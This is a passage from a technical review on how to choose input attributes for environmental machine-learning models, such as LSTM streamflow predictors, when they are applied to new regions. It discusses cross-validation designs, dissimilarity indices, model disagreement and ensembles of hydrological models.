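Soil data seem worth adding if judged by the median score, but they also produced the lowest score in the table. The lowest score can mislead too. Climate data rank best on it, by 0.1, only because every input set did badly in one of the French areas. In Austria and Denmark, the models with climate data scored almost seven points below the best input set. Measuring each set's shortfall from the best set in the same region corrects for regions that are hard to predict with any inputs, so it is useful to report the shortfall along with the median and the lowest score.

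### Forward feature selection

Testing every possible combination of 26 attributes is impractical. *Forward feature selection* is a search that tests only a few hundred combinations. Meyer and Ludwig (2026), in *Introduction to CAST*, a guide to a software package for the programming language R, describe a version that uses spatial cross-validation:

1. Divide the training places into regions.
2. For every possible pair of inputs, train a model with each region held out in turn and calculate the held-out error. Keep the pair with the lowest error.
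3. Add each of the remaining inputs to the current set, one at a time, and repeat the test. Keep the input that lowers the error most.
4. Repeat step 3 until no remaining input lowers the error.

For 26 attributes, the search tests 325 pairs and at most 300 larger sets. With seven regions, that is up to 4,375 training runs, which is feasible for a random forest but takes a lot of compute for an LSTM. Because the search starts with pairs, it can find two inputs that are useful only in combination. It then adds one input at a time, so it may stop too early if two further inputs help only when added together. The software has an option to continue past the first failure.

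Ludwig, Bahlmann and colleagues (2022), in *Developing transferable spatial prediction models*, applied the method to land cover in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. A random forest sorted satellite pixels into six classes, such as forest, grassland and roads. Its 12 candidate inputs were ten bands of colour and infrared light and two vegetation indices calculated from them. Each input was a median over one summer, so all 12 count as attributes here. The researchers also labelled land in three separate regions, which they used only for the final test.

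The search kept five inputs: green light, red light, two infrared bands and one vegetation index. In cross-validation, accuracy was 0.83 with these five inputs and 0.84 with the full set, a difference that Ludwig and colleagues attribute to chance. In the three separate regions, accuracy was 0.77 with the five inputs and 0.71 with the full set.

The cross-validation scores did not show this advantage, likely because the folds were random groups of hand-drawn patches, so many test patches probably had training patches nearby. The smaller set did better because the search left out inputs that added nothing measurable, even though the test was too easy to show that they did harm. The published accuracy combines the three regions, so it doesn't show whether the smaller set was better in each. In a related study of three global maps, Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022) found that this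 kind of selection caused no significant loss of accuracy in densely sampled areas.

### Separate regions for choosing and judging

In an example from Meyer and Ludwig's guide, a random forest predicts the number of plant species in 703 vegetation plots in South America. The search kept four of 11 inputs: mean temperature, yearly rainfall, rainfall in the driest month and elevation. This lowered the typical error from 34.2 to 32.7 species. But the lower error comes from the same folds that the search used to choose the inputs, so part of the gain may be luck. Meyer and Ludwig warn that the dataset is too small for robust results.

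Suppose that several input sets have the same average NSE over all possible regions, and that in any one region each set's NSE differs from that average by an independent chance amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each set's mean over seven regions then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√7, or 0.038. The highest of these means will overstate the true average by an expected 0.032 with three candidate sets, 0.058 with ten and 0.095 with 100. For comparison, attributes raised the median NSE in held-out regions by 0.031 in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Real input sets overlap, so their scores tend to vary together, which makes the overstatement smaller, but forward selection compares hundreds of sets, which makes it larger.

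*Nested cross-validation* avoids the problem by choosing and judging on different regions. With seven regions, it works like this:

1. Set one region aside.
2. Hold out each of the other six in turn, and choose the input set that does best in these six tests.
3. Train a model with that input set on all six regions, and test it once on the region set aside.
4. Repeat the process until each of the seven regions has been the one set aside.

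The seven scores from step 3 estimate how well the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs, works in a new region. The chosen input set may differ between rounds, which is a sign that the choice depends on which regions are available. To get a model for use, the practitioner chooses the inputs once more with all seven regions.

*mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), a paper on another R package, recommends nesting for tuning a model's settings, with the same spatial method in the inner and outer tests, because tuning is part of fitting a model and so shouldn't use information from the test data. The same is true of choosing inputs. Ratsakatika and colleagues used nesting this way to tune their models but compared the input sets on the outer blocks, so the winning set's score may still be slightly too high.

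The main drawback is the number of training runs. Comparing three input sets takes 21 runs in a plain test with seven regions and 133 in a nested one. Forward selection from 26 attributes could take more than 26,000. Each inner model in the nested test also trains on only five of the seven regions, which may favour smaller input sets than the full data would support. Reserving a few regions for a single final test, as Ludwig and colleagues did, takes fewer runs, but the result then depends on those few regions.

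### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Some statisticians reject spatial cross-validation for judging maps. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) treated an existing map of Amazon forest biomass as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 one-kilometre squares from it, trained a random forest with 28 inputs and compared the error estimated by each validation method with the true error over the whole map.

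Random folds gave almost unbiased estimates when the 500 squares were spread regularly or at random, but were too optimistic when the squares were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic in all three cases. Wadoux and colleagues explain that it tests a model only far from its training data, whereas much of a well-sampled map lies close to a measurement. Increasing the distance between training and test data makes the test data more independent but also forces the model to extrapolate, and they see no proper solution to this conflict.

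Some researchers recommend measuring the target at new locations drawn at random with known probabilities. This gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error without assuming anything about how similar neighbouring places are. But it requires measurements throughout the area of interest, which someone predicting for an unmeasured region doesn't have.

Defenders of spatial tests, such as Meyer and Pebesma, reply that if a model has to predict far from its training data, the test should create similar distances. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which the model had to predict an area with no training data. There, even spatial cross-validation underestimated the true error, because the new area differed from anything in the training data. The critics' objection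 that spatial tests are too harsh therefore applies to filling in a well-sampled map, but the same tests may be too lenient for a new region.

Linnenbrink and colleagues favour folds that adapt to the task. One such method looks at how far the places to be predicted are from their nearest training place, and how far the held-out places are from theirs. If G_use(d) and G_test(d) are the shares of these distances that are no greater than d, the method looks for the folds that minimise

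W = ∫ |G_test(d) − G_use(d)| dd

In the South American example, folds chosen by this method came closest to the real task of mapping the continent. Random folds tested predictions only a few hundred metres from the training data, while holding out whole countries set a harder task than the mapping itself. In the Amazon simulation, the method's folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the one with an entirely new area.

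*Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, 2026) summarises the present view that the right test depends on where the training data lie relative to the places of interest. Random folds suit samples spread randomly over the area, spatial folds suit extrapolation, and adaptive folds cover the range between them. It is still unclear whether to form the folds by geographic distance or by how much the inputs differ. Nowosad and colleagues also point out that researchers can see where a model fails only if they calculate scores separately for different regions, and they would withhold predictions for places that the training data don't represent. The review isn't neutral, since all three researchers who proposed the adaptive approach as a new category of test helped write it, but both sides agree that random folds give overly optimistic scores for clustered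 data.

The dispute is mainly about how to estimate the size of a map's errors. Choosing an input set depends only on how the candidates rank, so a test that overstates every error equally would still find the best one. But testing at the wrong distance can change the ranking, as in the example where copying from a neighbour was better up to 35 kilometres and worse beyond that.

### What seven regions can't show

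Seven regions give only seven results for each input set, too few to rank the sets reliably. If one set beats another in six of the seven, the evidence is weak, because two equally good sets would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Even if one set won in all seven regions, and those regions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would still include the possibility that it loses in up to 41% of all regions. The results also aren't fully independent, since any two of the seven models share most of their training data.

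Dividing the same land into 30 smaller regions would give more results, but each held-out region would be closer to the training data, so the test would again favour inputs that reveal location. Meyer and Pebesma similarly point out that data from a few clusters include some large distances but contain little independent information about how the target varies over them.

Testing on more held-out regions cannot rule out that the next region is unlike all the others. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the network without attributes had the lowest median score in five of the six regions outside the Southwest. Anyone choosing an input set from those six results would probably have rejected that network. Yet it did better in the Southwest than the network with the full set, which the researchers could discover only because the Southwest has gauges.

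## Warning signs before any data from the new region exist

Results from held-out regions can't show whether the next region resembles them. However, maps and satellites usually supply the new region's attributes long before anyone measures its rivers or crops. With those attributes, a practitioner can calculate how much the new places differ from the training places, compare different models' predictions there, and see how a prediction responds when one attribute changes.

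### Unfamiliar combinations of attributes

Comparing each attribute in the new region with its range in the training data misses unfamiliar combinations of attributes. In the earlier example with rainfall and forest fraction, only the correlation between the two differed in the new region, yet this made the extra error from a wrong choice of attributes 19.5 times as large.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a *dissimilarity index* that considers all the attributes together. They standardise each attribute by subtracting its mean over the training places and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two places a and b is then

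d(a, b) = √ Σⱼ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the importance of attribute j to the model. One way to measure importance is to shuffle an attribute's values among the places and see how much the model's error rises. The index for a new place k is

DI(k) = minᵢ d(k, i) / d̄

Here minᵢ d(k, i) is the distance from place k to the nearest training place, and d̄ is the average distance between pairs of training places. An index of 0 means that some training place has the same attributes as place k.

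To decide how large an index is acceptable, Meyer and Pebesma also calculate it for every training place, using the nearest training place from a different cross-validation fold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. The *area of applicability* consists of all places with an index no higher than the threshold. The software now uses a slightly different default, which Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimation of local training data point densities*. The threshold is now the highest value that remains after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile.

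Inside this area, the cross-validation error should hold on average, because the test places in cross-validation were about as far from their training data as places in the area are from the full training data. The area therefore depends on how the data are split into folds. Random folds of clustered data give a low error that applies to a small area, while regional folds give a higher error that applies to a larger one.

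Take seven invented training basins, where steeper land generally receives more rain, and one new basin:

| Basin | Mean rainfall (mm) | Slope (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 4 |
| B | 600 | 2 |
| C | 700 | 6 |
| D | 800 | 8 |
| E | 900 | 10 |
| F | 1,000 | 14 |
| G | 1,100 | 12 |
| New | 600 | 12 |

The standard deviations over the training basins are 216 mm and 4.32 degrees. Suppose rainfall has an importance of 2 and slope has an importance of 1. The new basin is then closest to C. The difference in rainfall contributes 2 × 100/216 = 0.93, and the difference in slope contributes 6/4.32 = 1.39, so the distance is √(0.93² + 1.39²) = 1.67. The average distance between training basins is 2.79, which gives an index of 1.67/2.79 = 0.60.

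If each training basin forms its own fold, they all have an index of 0.37, which is therefore the threshold. The new basin lies outside the area of applicability, although 600 mm and 12 degrees both occur in the training data. A basin with 600 mm and a slope of 4 degrees would have an index of 0.17 and lie well inside.

If the model ignored slope, the new basin would match B exactly and its index would be 0. The index is therefore a poor way to choose between input sets, because a place has fewer ways to look unfamiliar when there are fewer inputs. Linnenbrink and colleagues also warn that when a model lacks important inputs, a distant region can look familiar even though different relations apply there. None of the five attributes that failed in the Northwest described climate, so an index based on them would have ignored the region's large differences in precipitation.

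A fairer comparison uses one index, based on every available attribute, for all the candidate input sets. The software can calculate this index without a trained model by weighting all attributes equally, as Meyer (2026) explains in the tutorial *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*. The index measures how unusual the region is, regardless of which input set the practitioner chooses.

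### How well distance predicts error

Meyer and Pebesma tested the index on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with a random forest trained on 25 to 100 places. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one example, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it, while the cross-validation estimate was 0.08. The index correlated at 0.71 with the true error, or 0.62 when all attributes had equal weight.

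These conditions were favourable, because the simulated target depended only on attributes that the model received, and did so in the same way everywhere. Even then, the error inside the area does not always closely match the cross-validation estimate. In an example from Meyer's tutorial with 15 clusters of training places, the typical error inside the area was 3,309, a third higher than the estimate of 2,495. The boundary still separated better predictions from much worse ones, since the error outside the area was 10,855.

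The index can be the same whether a place has one similar training place or fifty. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count how many training places lie within the threshold distance. In their two simulations, this count accounted for 74% and 71% of the variation in error within the area of applicability, compared with 57% and 40% for the index. The count is especially relevant to overfitting because a single similar training basin may be unusual in some way that no attribute describes.

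Recent tests on real data give weaker results. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade through ports from satellite images. Over 60 random splits of the American ports, the rank correlation between the index and the error averaged 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. It was positive in 56 of the splits, so the index contained some information, but not enough to judge an individual port. The model was then applied to 35 Russian ports. None exceeded the largest index in the American data, but 33 were in the top quarter of that range. This is a reason to report the index itself as well as whether a place exceeds a threshold.

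How distance is measured also matters. For a model that adds local detail to maps of extreme heat, *Less is more* (2026) found that distance from the centre of the training data predicted the error with an R² of 0.90. A measure that also allowed for the correlation between temperature and humidity had an R² of only 0.73, because that correlation changed sign between months. The share of cases outside the training range predicted the error with an R² of 0.66. The data covered only eight months, so this ranking may not apply elsewhere.

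Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted tree height and elevation from the outputs of AlphaEarth and TESSERA. They recoded each model's output as a much longer list of mostly zero values, hoping to separate features that the original numbers mix together. Distances based on the new list ranked the tree height errors better in 77 of 88 tests with AlphaEarth and 75 of 88 with TESSERA, but ranked the elevation errors better in only about half the tests. Benson and colleagues conclude that users should check a distance measure against held-out errors for each new target. Meyer and Ludwig describe software that can do this by fitting a curve to the held-out errors at different values of the index.

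Distance from the training data can warn of extrapolation and of gaps in that data, where overfitting, attributes used as labels and arbitrary gap filling do most harm. A large distance doesn't prove that the model will fail, since it may extrapolate correctly, nor does a short distance prove that a place is safe. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin images, found that pictures from a different source had a smaller median distance from the training data than test pictures from the original source, in all 13 versions of the model. Distance also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the output, because it depends only on the inputs.

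### Disagreement between models

If several models make very different predictions for the same river, most of them must be wrong. By the earlier formula for averaging, their average squared error is the squared error of their average prediction plus their disagreement, which is the mean squared distance of the predictions from that average. The average squared error is therefore at least as large as the disagreement, which we can calculate without knowing the true flow. For example, if three models predict flows of 2, 6 and 10, the disagreement is 32/3, or about 10.7, so their root-mean-square error is at least about 3.3 whatever the true flow is. If all three predict 6, the disagreement is 0, but the true flow could still be 20, so agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate.

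The easiest disagreement check to run compares the predictions of networks that differ only in their random seeds. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten such LSTMs on 269 catchments in western Canada and tested them on later years. The errors were about twice as large as the spread between the networks would suggest at ordinary flows, about four times at the highest predicted flows, and 18 times when the flow exceeded the highest in the training record. The spread was good at ranking days by the size of their errors, but predicted flow alone was almost as good. Because the networks were tested on the same catchments they were trained on, the experiment doesn't show how well the spread would indicate errors in a new region.

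Networks with different seeds share their inputs, their training data and any systematic error in the weather records, and they may also extrapolate alike. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested ordinary neural networks on a simple curve beyond the range of their training data. Their predictions all continued in a straight line in the same direction, so the networks agreed closely but were badly wrong.

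The linear example from Khani and Liang shows the same problem. Gradient descent from zero always reaches the same smallest weights, so repeated training runs would agree exactly. At the place (1, 0, 1), where the true target is 4, every run with the extra input s predicts 0, while a model without s predicts 2. Comparing models with and without s therefore reveals a problem that comparing runs with different seeds would miss, even though both predictions are wrong.

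Disagreement between models with different inputs can't show which model is better. In the example with rainfall (a₁) and forest fraction (a₂), if training data are ample, the predictions with and without a₂ differ by θ₂·r at each place. The mean squared difference is M·θ₂², which is 0.024 at home and 0.48 in the new region. This increase is a clear warning that the choice of inputs matters there. But the disagreement is the same whichever model is worse. If forest has the same effect in the new region as at home, the model without a₂ has an extra mean squared error of 0.48, and if forest has no effect there, the model with a₂ has that extra error.

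Researchers have tested disagreement most thoroughly on classifiers, which sort cases into categories. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that the share of cases on which two networks disagree is often close to their error rate, sometimes even on a new kind of image. The theoretical explanation holds only if the networks' confidence matches how often they are right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that this match can get worse as disagreement grows, and that checking it on new data requires knowing the correct answers.

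In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often each pair of networks in a large set gave the same answer, first on familiar data and then on new data. They plotted each pair's two agreement rates as a point. When the points fell on a straight line, the networks' accuracies on familiar and new data fell on nearly the same line, so they could estimate accuracy on the new data without its correct answers. On datasets where this pattern held, the estimates were off by at most about 2 percentage points on average.

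| Images | R² of the line for agreement | R² of the line for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The result for satellite images is encouraging because that test involved new years and regions. The absence of a line is a warning that accuracy in the training regions is a poor guide to accuracy in new ones. But the method needs many networks, and Baek and colleagues developed it for classifiers, so it doesn't apply directly to predicting river flow.

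Broader tests have been less favourable. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting a model's performance without knowing the correct answers, including agreement, on 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that earlier methods' estimates were least reliable when the shift was large.

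Disagreement between models trained with different random seeds is most useful for detecting predictions that depend on chance differences in training, such as how a network interpolates between labels, as in the German groundwater experiment. Disagreement between models trained on different input sets can also show that an omitted or substituted attribute matters. Both comparisons may fail to reveal a changed relation between inputs and target if all the models learned the old one.

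### Changing one attribute

An *altered-attribute test* changes an attribute of a real place, keeps the weather and the trained model the same, and checks whether the prediction moves in the direction known from field evidence. The simulated forest loss described earlier was such a test.

Attributes that describe the same thing have to change together. Removing half the trees from a basin but leaving its leaf cover unchanged describes a place that can't exist. Changing one attribute alone can also hide a fault in the model, as Khani and Liang's example shows. The true effect of z₃ is 2, but a model that also uses s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ predicts z₁ + s. Raising z₃ by 1 while keeping s fixed doesn't change the prediction. If s changes too, as it must, the prediction falls by 2 instead of rising by 2.

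Changes to an attribute are best kept modest and tested at places in the new region, since a model may respond correctly to the attribute in one landscape and wrongly in another. The result should be reported for each seed and place, because an average increase can hide many decreases. *Streamflow forecasting in ungauged basins with CNN-LSTM and radar-based precipitation* (2025) reports a more favourable result than the forest test. In controlled experiments, a network that reads maps of rainfall and land produced physically plausible runoff patterns without being given explicit physical rules.

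Testing the direction of an effect can expose one that a model learned wrongly because of overfitting, a spurious correlation or gap filling. The test is less informative about the effect's size. In an earlier example, an attribute's effect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the new region, which made including it harmful, but its direction was still correct, so the test would have missed the problem. The test can detect a changed relation only if someone already knows the correct direction in the new region. For example, the link between vegetation and groundwater often has opposite signs in dry and humid climates, so field evidence from one may be misleading in the other.

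A model can also fail the test and still predict well. For example, widening a river's channel adds no water, but a model that predicts more flow for wider channels may be accurate wherever rivers carved their own channels. The test is therefore most useful for attributes that affect the target directly, and for models that must predict the result of an intervention such as felling trees.

### What a few local measurements add

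A model can pass all these checks and still fail because the relation between its inputs and the target is different in the new region. As Benson and colleagues point out, detecting such a change requires measurements of the target there. The number needed depends on the size of the change.

In the two-attribute example, adding a₂ reduces the error in the new region only if its effect there, θ₂′, is more than 0.25, half its effect at home. Suppose that we measure the target at n places in the new region. We can subtract the prediction of the model without a₂ from each measurement and see how the remainder varies with r. If the rest of the relation is unchanged, this gives an estimate of θ₂′ with a standard error of

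σ / √(nM)

If σ = 1 and M = 1.9, about four places are enough to put the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of −0.5 entirely below 0.25. An estimate of 0.1 would need about 90 places. A few measurements can therefore reveal a reversed effect, but not a moderately weaker one. The calculation assumes that we know the noise variance and that the places are independent. Neighbouring places add less information, so it is better to spread the measurements over the region. For a river, each place also needs a flow record long enough to compare with the models' predictions.

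We can also use the formula to choose where to measure. The two models differ most where r is large, and measuring at places where r² averages three times M would reduce the 90 to about 30. Places chosen this way are good for comparing input sets, but they give a biased estimate of accuracy across the whole region. As Linnenbrink and colleagues emphasise, an unbiased estimate requires a random sample of the places where the model will be used.

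Local measurements, such as the flow duration curves in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, can also serve as inputs. But adding a few curves helped only modestly, and using local measurements this way does not replace checking whether an input set has failed.

### A procedure for choosing between input sets

1. List the candidate input sets in advance, including one without attributes. Leave out coordinates, and any attribute known to have a different effect in the new region.
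2. Compare the sets in region hold-out tests, nested if possible, at distances similar to those in the intended use. Keep every set that isn't clearly worse than the best, and note its largest shortfall in any region.
3. Calculate one dissimilarity index for the new region from all available attributes with equal weights, and another for each remaining set with the model's own weights. Mark the places above the threshold and those with few similar training places.
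4. Train each remaining set with several seeds and compare the predictions in the new region. Judge the disagreement against the disagreement in held-out regions, where the actual errors are known.
5. Alter attributes whose direct effect is well established. Reject a set if its predictions move the wrong way in many places or with many seeds, particularly if the model has to predict the effect of an intervention.
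6. If the remaining sets still disagree, measure the target at a few well-separated places where their predictions differ most, and reject any set that clearly fails. If the budget allows, measure a separate random sample to estimate the accuracy of the chosen model.
7. If measurement is impossible, average the predictions of the remaining sets instead of picking one. Publish the disagreement with the predictions, and withhold predictions for places outside the area of applicability, as Nowosad and colleagues recommend.

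## Ensembles, physical structure and better descriptors

Without measurements of the target in a new region, a practitioner can't find out which input set is best there. Averaging models with different inputs, or building physical laws into the model, can still make the predictions depend less on that choice. Better descriptions of places may also reduce the risk that an added attribute makes predictions worse, because the attributes would be less inaccurate.

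### When averaging cancels errors

An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, by the earlier formula for averaging. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result in 1994, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) builds on it. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows that it also holds for weighted averages. The result follows because each model's error is its deviation from the average prediction plus the error of that average. When these errors are squared and averaged over the models, the cross terms add up to zero because deviations from a weighted average cancel.

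More disagreement doesn't automatically mean a better average. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) points out that making models more diverse may also increase their average error. The earlier example with rainfall (a₁) and forest fraction (a₂) shows when different inputs help. With ample training data, the model with a₂ gives r, the part of a₂ that rainfall doesn't predict, a weight of θ₂ = 0.5. The model without a₂ gives it a weight of 0, so the average of the two gives it 0.25. If the true effect in the new region is θ₂′ and the mean of r² there is 1, the added squared errors are:

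| True effect, θ₂′ | With a₂ | Without a₂ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

When the true effect lies between 0 and 0.5, one model overestimates it and the other underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. The average beats both models if the effect is between 0.125 and 0.375. When the effect is −0.5, both models overestimate it, and the average is much worse than the model without a₂. In every row, however, the average's error is 0.0625 lower than the mean error of the two models. This difference measures how much the models' predictions disagree, which doesn't depend on the true effect.

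Errors that all the models share also limit what a larger ensemble can do. Suppose that K models have errors with mean zero and variance v, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.8, averaging two models reduces the error to 0.90v and averaging ten reduces it to 0.82v, but it can't fall below 0.80v however many are added. A different kind of model may therefore be worth adding even if it is less accurate. If two models' errors correlate at 0.5, averaging them beats the better one as long as the other's typical error is no more than about 30% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, it can be only about 5% larger.

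### Separate models for each weather dataset

Li and colleagues, whose averaged models scored about 0.70 in held-out regions, varied the weather data and the type of model. They used three weather datasets for the CAMELS basins (Daymet, NLDAS and Maurer), which differ in resolution and production method and so contain different errors. On each dataset they trained an LSTM and δHBV, a model that combines a neural network with water-balance equations. They also trained one LSTM on all three datasets at once. Repeating this with three random seeds for every hold-out test took 378 training runs.

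These are the median NSE scores in held-out regions, each averaged over the three seeds:

| Weather data | LSTM | δHBV | LSTM and δHBV averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| NLDAS | 0.546 | 0.592 | 0.618 |
| Maurer | 0.562 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| Separate models for all three, averaged | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| One model given all three | 0.624 | not tested | not tested |

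Three LSTMs, each trained on one dataset, did better on average than a single LSTM trained on all three. Li and colleagues suggest that the single LSTM overfitted to redundant information in the three datasets, and they warn against giving all available data to one model.

However, that comparison is between three networks and one. When the researchers averaged three copies of the all-data LSTM that differed only in their random seeds, the median rose to 0.666, slightly above the 0.656 for separate datasets. The averaged copies also scored slightly higher with random hold-out (0.781 against 0.768) and with new years (0.820 against 0.808). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging, so the results are good evidence for using several networks but not for keeping the datasets separate.

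The evidence for adding a different type of model is stronger. Adding δHBV to the three LSTMs raised the median by 0.011 for new years, 0.018 for random hold-out and 0.045 for held-out regions. Li and colleagues explain that an LSTM's predictions vary a lot with its data and starting weights, while δHBV's vary less but have persistent errors because its equations are fixed. These two kinds of error can partly offset each other. δHBV was also the better model in held-out regions, where adding the LSTMs to the three δHBV models raised the median by only 0.016.

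Adding a member to an ensemble can also make it worse in new regions. When Li and colleagues added the all-data LSTM to the six models, the median for held-out regions fell from 0.701 to 0.689, although the median for new years rose from 0.819 to 0.823.

The formula guarantees an improvement over the average member only for squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes an extension to some other scores, including one for probability forecasts, but not to all. In held-out regions, the six-model average had a median KGE of 0.650, while the δHBV models without the LSTMs had 0.662. This is probably because models often predict a flood's peak on different days, which makes their average flatter than the real flood, and KGE penalises predictions that vary too little.

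Equal weights worked best among the schemes Li and colleagues tried. To see how much other weights could improve the results, they also chose the weights for each basin using its flows from the test period. This raised the median from 0.821 to 0.844 for new years and from 0.705 to 0.791 for held-out regions. Part of the gain comes from fitting the weights to the test data, and this method requires flow measurements. Still, the larger gain for held-out regions suggests that knowing which model to trust helps much more in a new region.

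Even the full ensemble scored only 0.3 to 0.4 in many basins on the Great Plains, where weather stations are sparse. All the LSTMs received the same attributes, so the experiment doesn't show what averaging models trained on different attribute sets would achieve. The input-selection ensemble of Feng and colleagues is more direct evidence of that. *Deep learning approaches for improving prediction of daily stream temperature* reports that a similar ensemble moderately reduced overfitting to attributes.

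### Water-balance equations with learned parameters

δHBV is a *differentiable hydrological model*. Its physical part, HBV, is a Swedish model from the 1970s that treats a basin as a few connected stores of water: snow, soil, and upper and lower groundwater. Each day, simple equations move water between the stores, the air and the river. The equations contain parameters, such as how quickly groundwater drains, which hydrologists traditionally adjust for each basin until the model matches its flow record.

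In δHBV, a neural network sets the parameters instead:

θ = LSTM(x, a)

Q = HBV(x, θ)

Here x is the weather, a is the list of attributes, θ is the list of parameters and Q is the predicted flow. "Differentiable" means that the program tracks how a small change in each parameter would change the flow. Training can then trace an error in the flow back through the equations and adjust the network's weights. The network learns the parameters from flow records alone, so their correct values don't have to be known. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) introduced these models and reported that they could perform about as well as an LSTM.

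One of the equations gives the amount of water that passes through the soil in a day:

R = I · (S/F)^β

I is the rain and meltwater entering the soil, S is the water already in the soil, F is the most it can hold and β is one of the learned parameters. If the soil is half full and 20 mm of rain falls, 10 mm passes through when β is 1, but only 2.5 mm does when β is 3. A misleading attribute can therefore cause a large error by leading the network to the wrong β. But the amount passing through can't be negative or exceed 20 mm, and the rest of the rain stays in the soil, where it can evaporate or drain later.

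The model also conserves water, so precipitation minus evaporation and river flow must equal the change in storage. Over many years the change in storage is small, so average flow is close to precipitation minus evaporation. HBV caps evaporation at the amount the weather could evaporate from wet ground. If that cap is 700 mm a year and precipitation is 1,500 mm, the model's average flow has to be between about 800 and 1,500 mm. These limits hold whatever the attributes are, but an LSTM doesn't have them.

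These limits are much less useful in a dry basin. If precipitation is 300 mm and potential evaporation is 1,500 mm, they allow any average flow from 0 to 300 mm. If the true flow is 30 mm, the prediction could still be ten times the true value.

In their 2023 study of δHBV, Feng and colleagues point to a second restriction, which applies in dry basins too. Attributes can affect δHBV only through its parameters, whereas in an LSTM they mix with the weather and the memory in every gate. The network in δHBV therefore has a simpler relation to learn, such as that between a basin's attributes and its β, which may hold in more places. Consistent with this, the map of β across the United States looked similar whether or not the network had trained on each basin's region, although it changed in some areas, such as the Dakotas and Florida.

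The same restrictions cause errors when the equations or the weather data are wrong. If a dataset reports too little rain, an LSTM can learn to compensate, but δHBV can't create the missing water. It also has no store for rain that leaves a basin through limestone caves, so it has to count this water as evaporation or river flow. Feng and colleagues think its groundwater equations are too simple to predict low flows well.

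### How much the equations help in held-out regions

Feng and colleagues compared δHBV with an LSTM in the seven regions, giving both models the same 35 attributes. In the version of δHBV shown here, two of the parameters could change from day to day. These are the median NSE scores:

| Weather data | LSTM, random hold-out | δHBV, random hold-out | LSTM, region hold-out | δHBV, region hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
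| Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With constant parameters, δHBV scored 0.56 on Maurer data and 0.60 on Daymet data in held-out regions. So with Maurer data, the equations alone hardly improved on the LSTM, and most of the gain came from making them more flexible.

δHBV had a much larger advantage in predicting how flow changed over ten years. For trends in annual mean flow, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.87 with random hold-out to 0.64 in held-out regions, while that of δHBV was 0.88 in held-out regions. For trends in high flows, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.27, but δHBV stayed at about 0.77. A planner who needs to know whether floods are getting larger in an unmeasured region would thus have more reason to prefer δHBV than the daily scores suggest.

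δHBV did better than the LSTM in nearly all regions except two in the middle of the country, and both models did equally badly in the Southern Great Plains. Its advantage was largest in the three regions with the most varied landscapes, including the Southwest. The water balance sets only loose limits in such a dry region, so the restricted role of the attributes is a more likely explanation there.

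The equations reduce the loss of performance in a new region but don't remove it. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Daymet data, the LSTM's median fell from 0.703 with random hold-out to 0.578 with region hold-out. The median for δHBV fell from 0.707 to 0.622, about two-thirds as much.

Neither study tested δHBV with fewer attributes, so we can't tell whether its equations specifically reduce the harm from misleading attributes or improve predictions generally. Li and colleagues gave δHBV several geological attributes that their LSTMs didn't receive, and it still outperformed them in held-out regions. This suggests that extra attributes do less harm when equations limit their effect, but testing this properly would require varying the attributes while keeping the model the same.

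### Satellite embeddings as attributes

In a 2026 preprint, Heudorfer and colleagues asked whether better attributes or better networks improve predictions more in basins without gauges. They argue that a neural network learns most from data close to actual measurements. They left soil and geology maps out of their new input sets because these maps rely on experts' judgement and have more local evidence behind them in some places than in others. They replaced the usual vegetation attributes with satellite data from two sources. MODIS records reflected light in seven bands, and AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers per location, known as *embeddings*.

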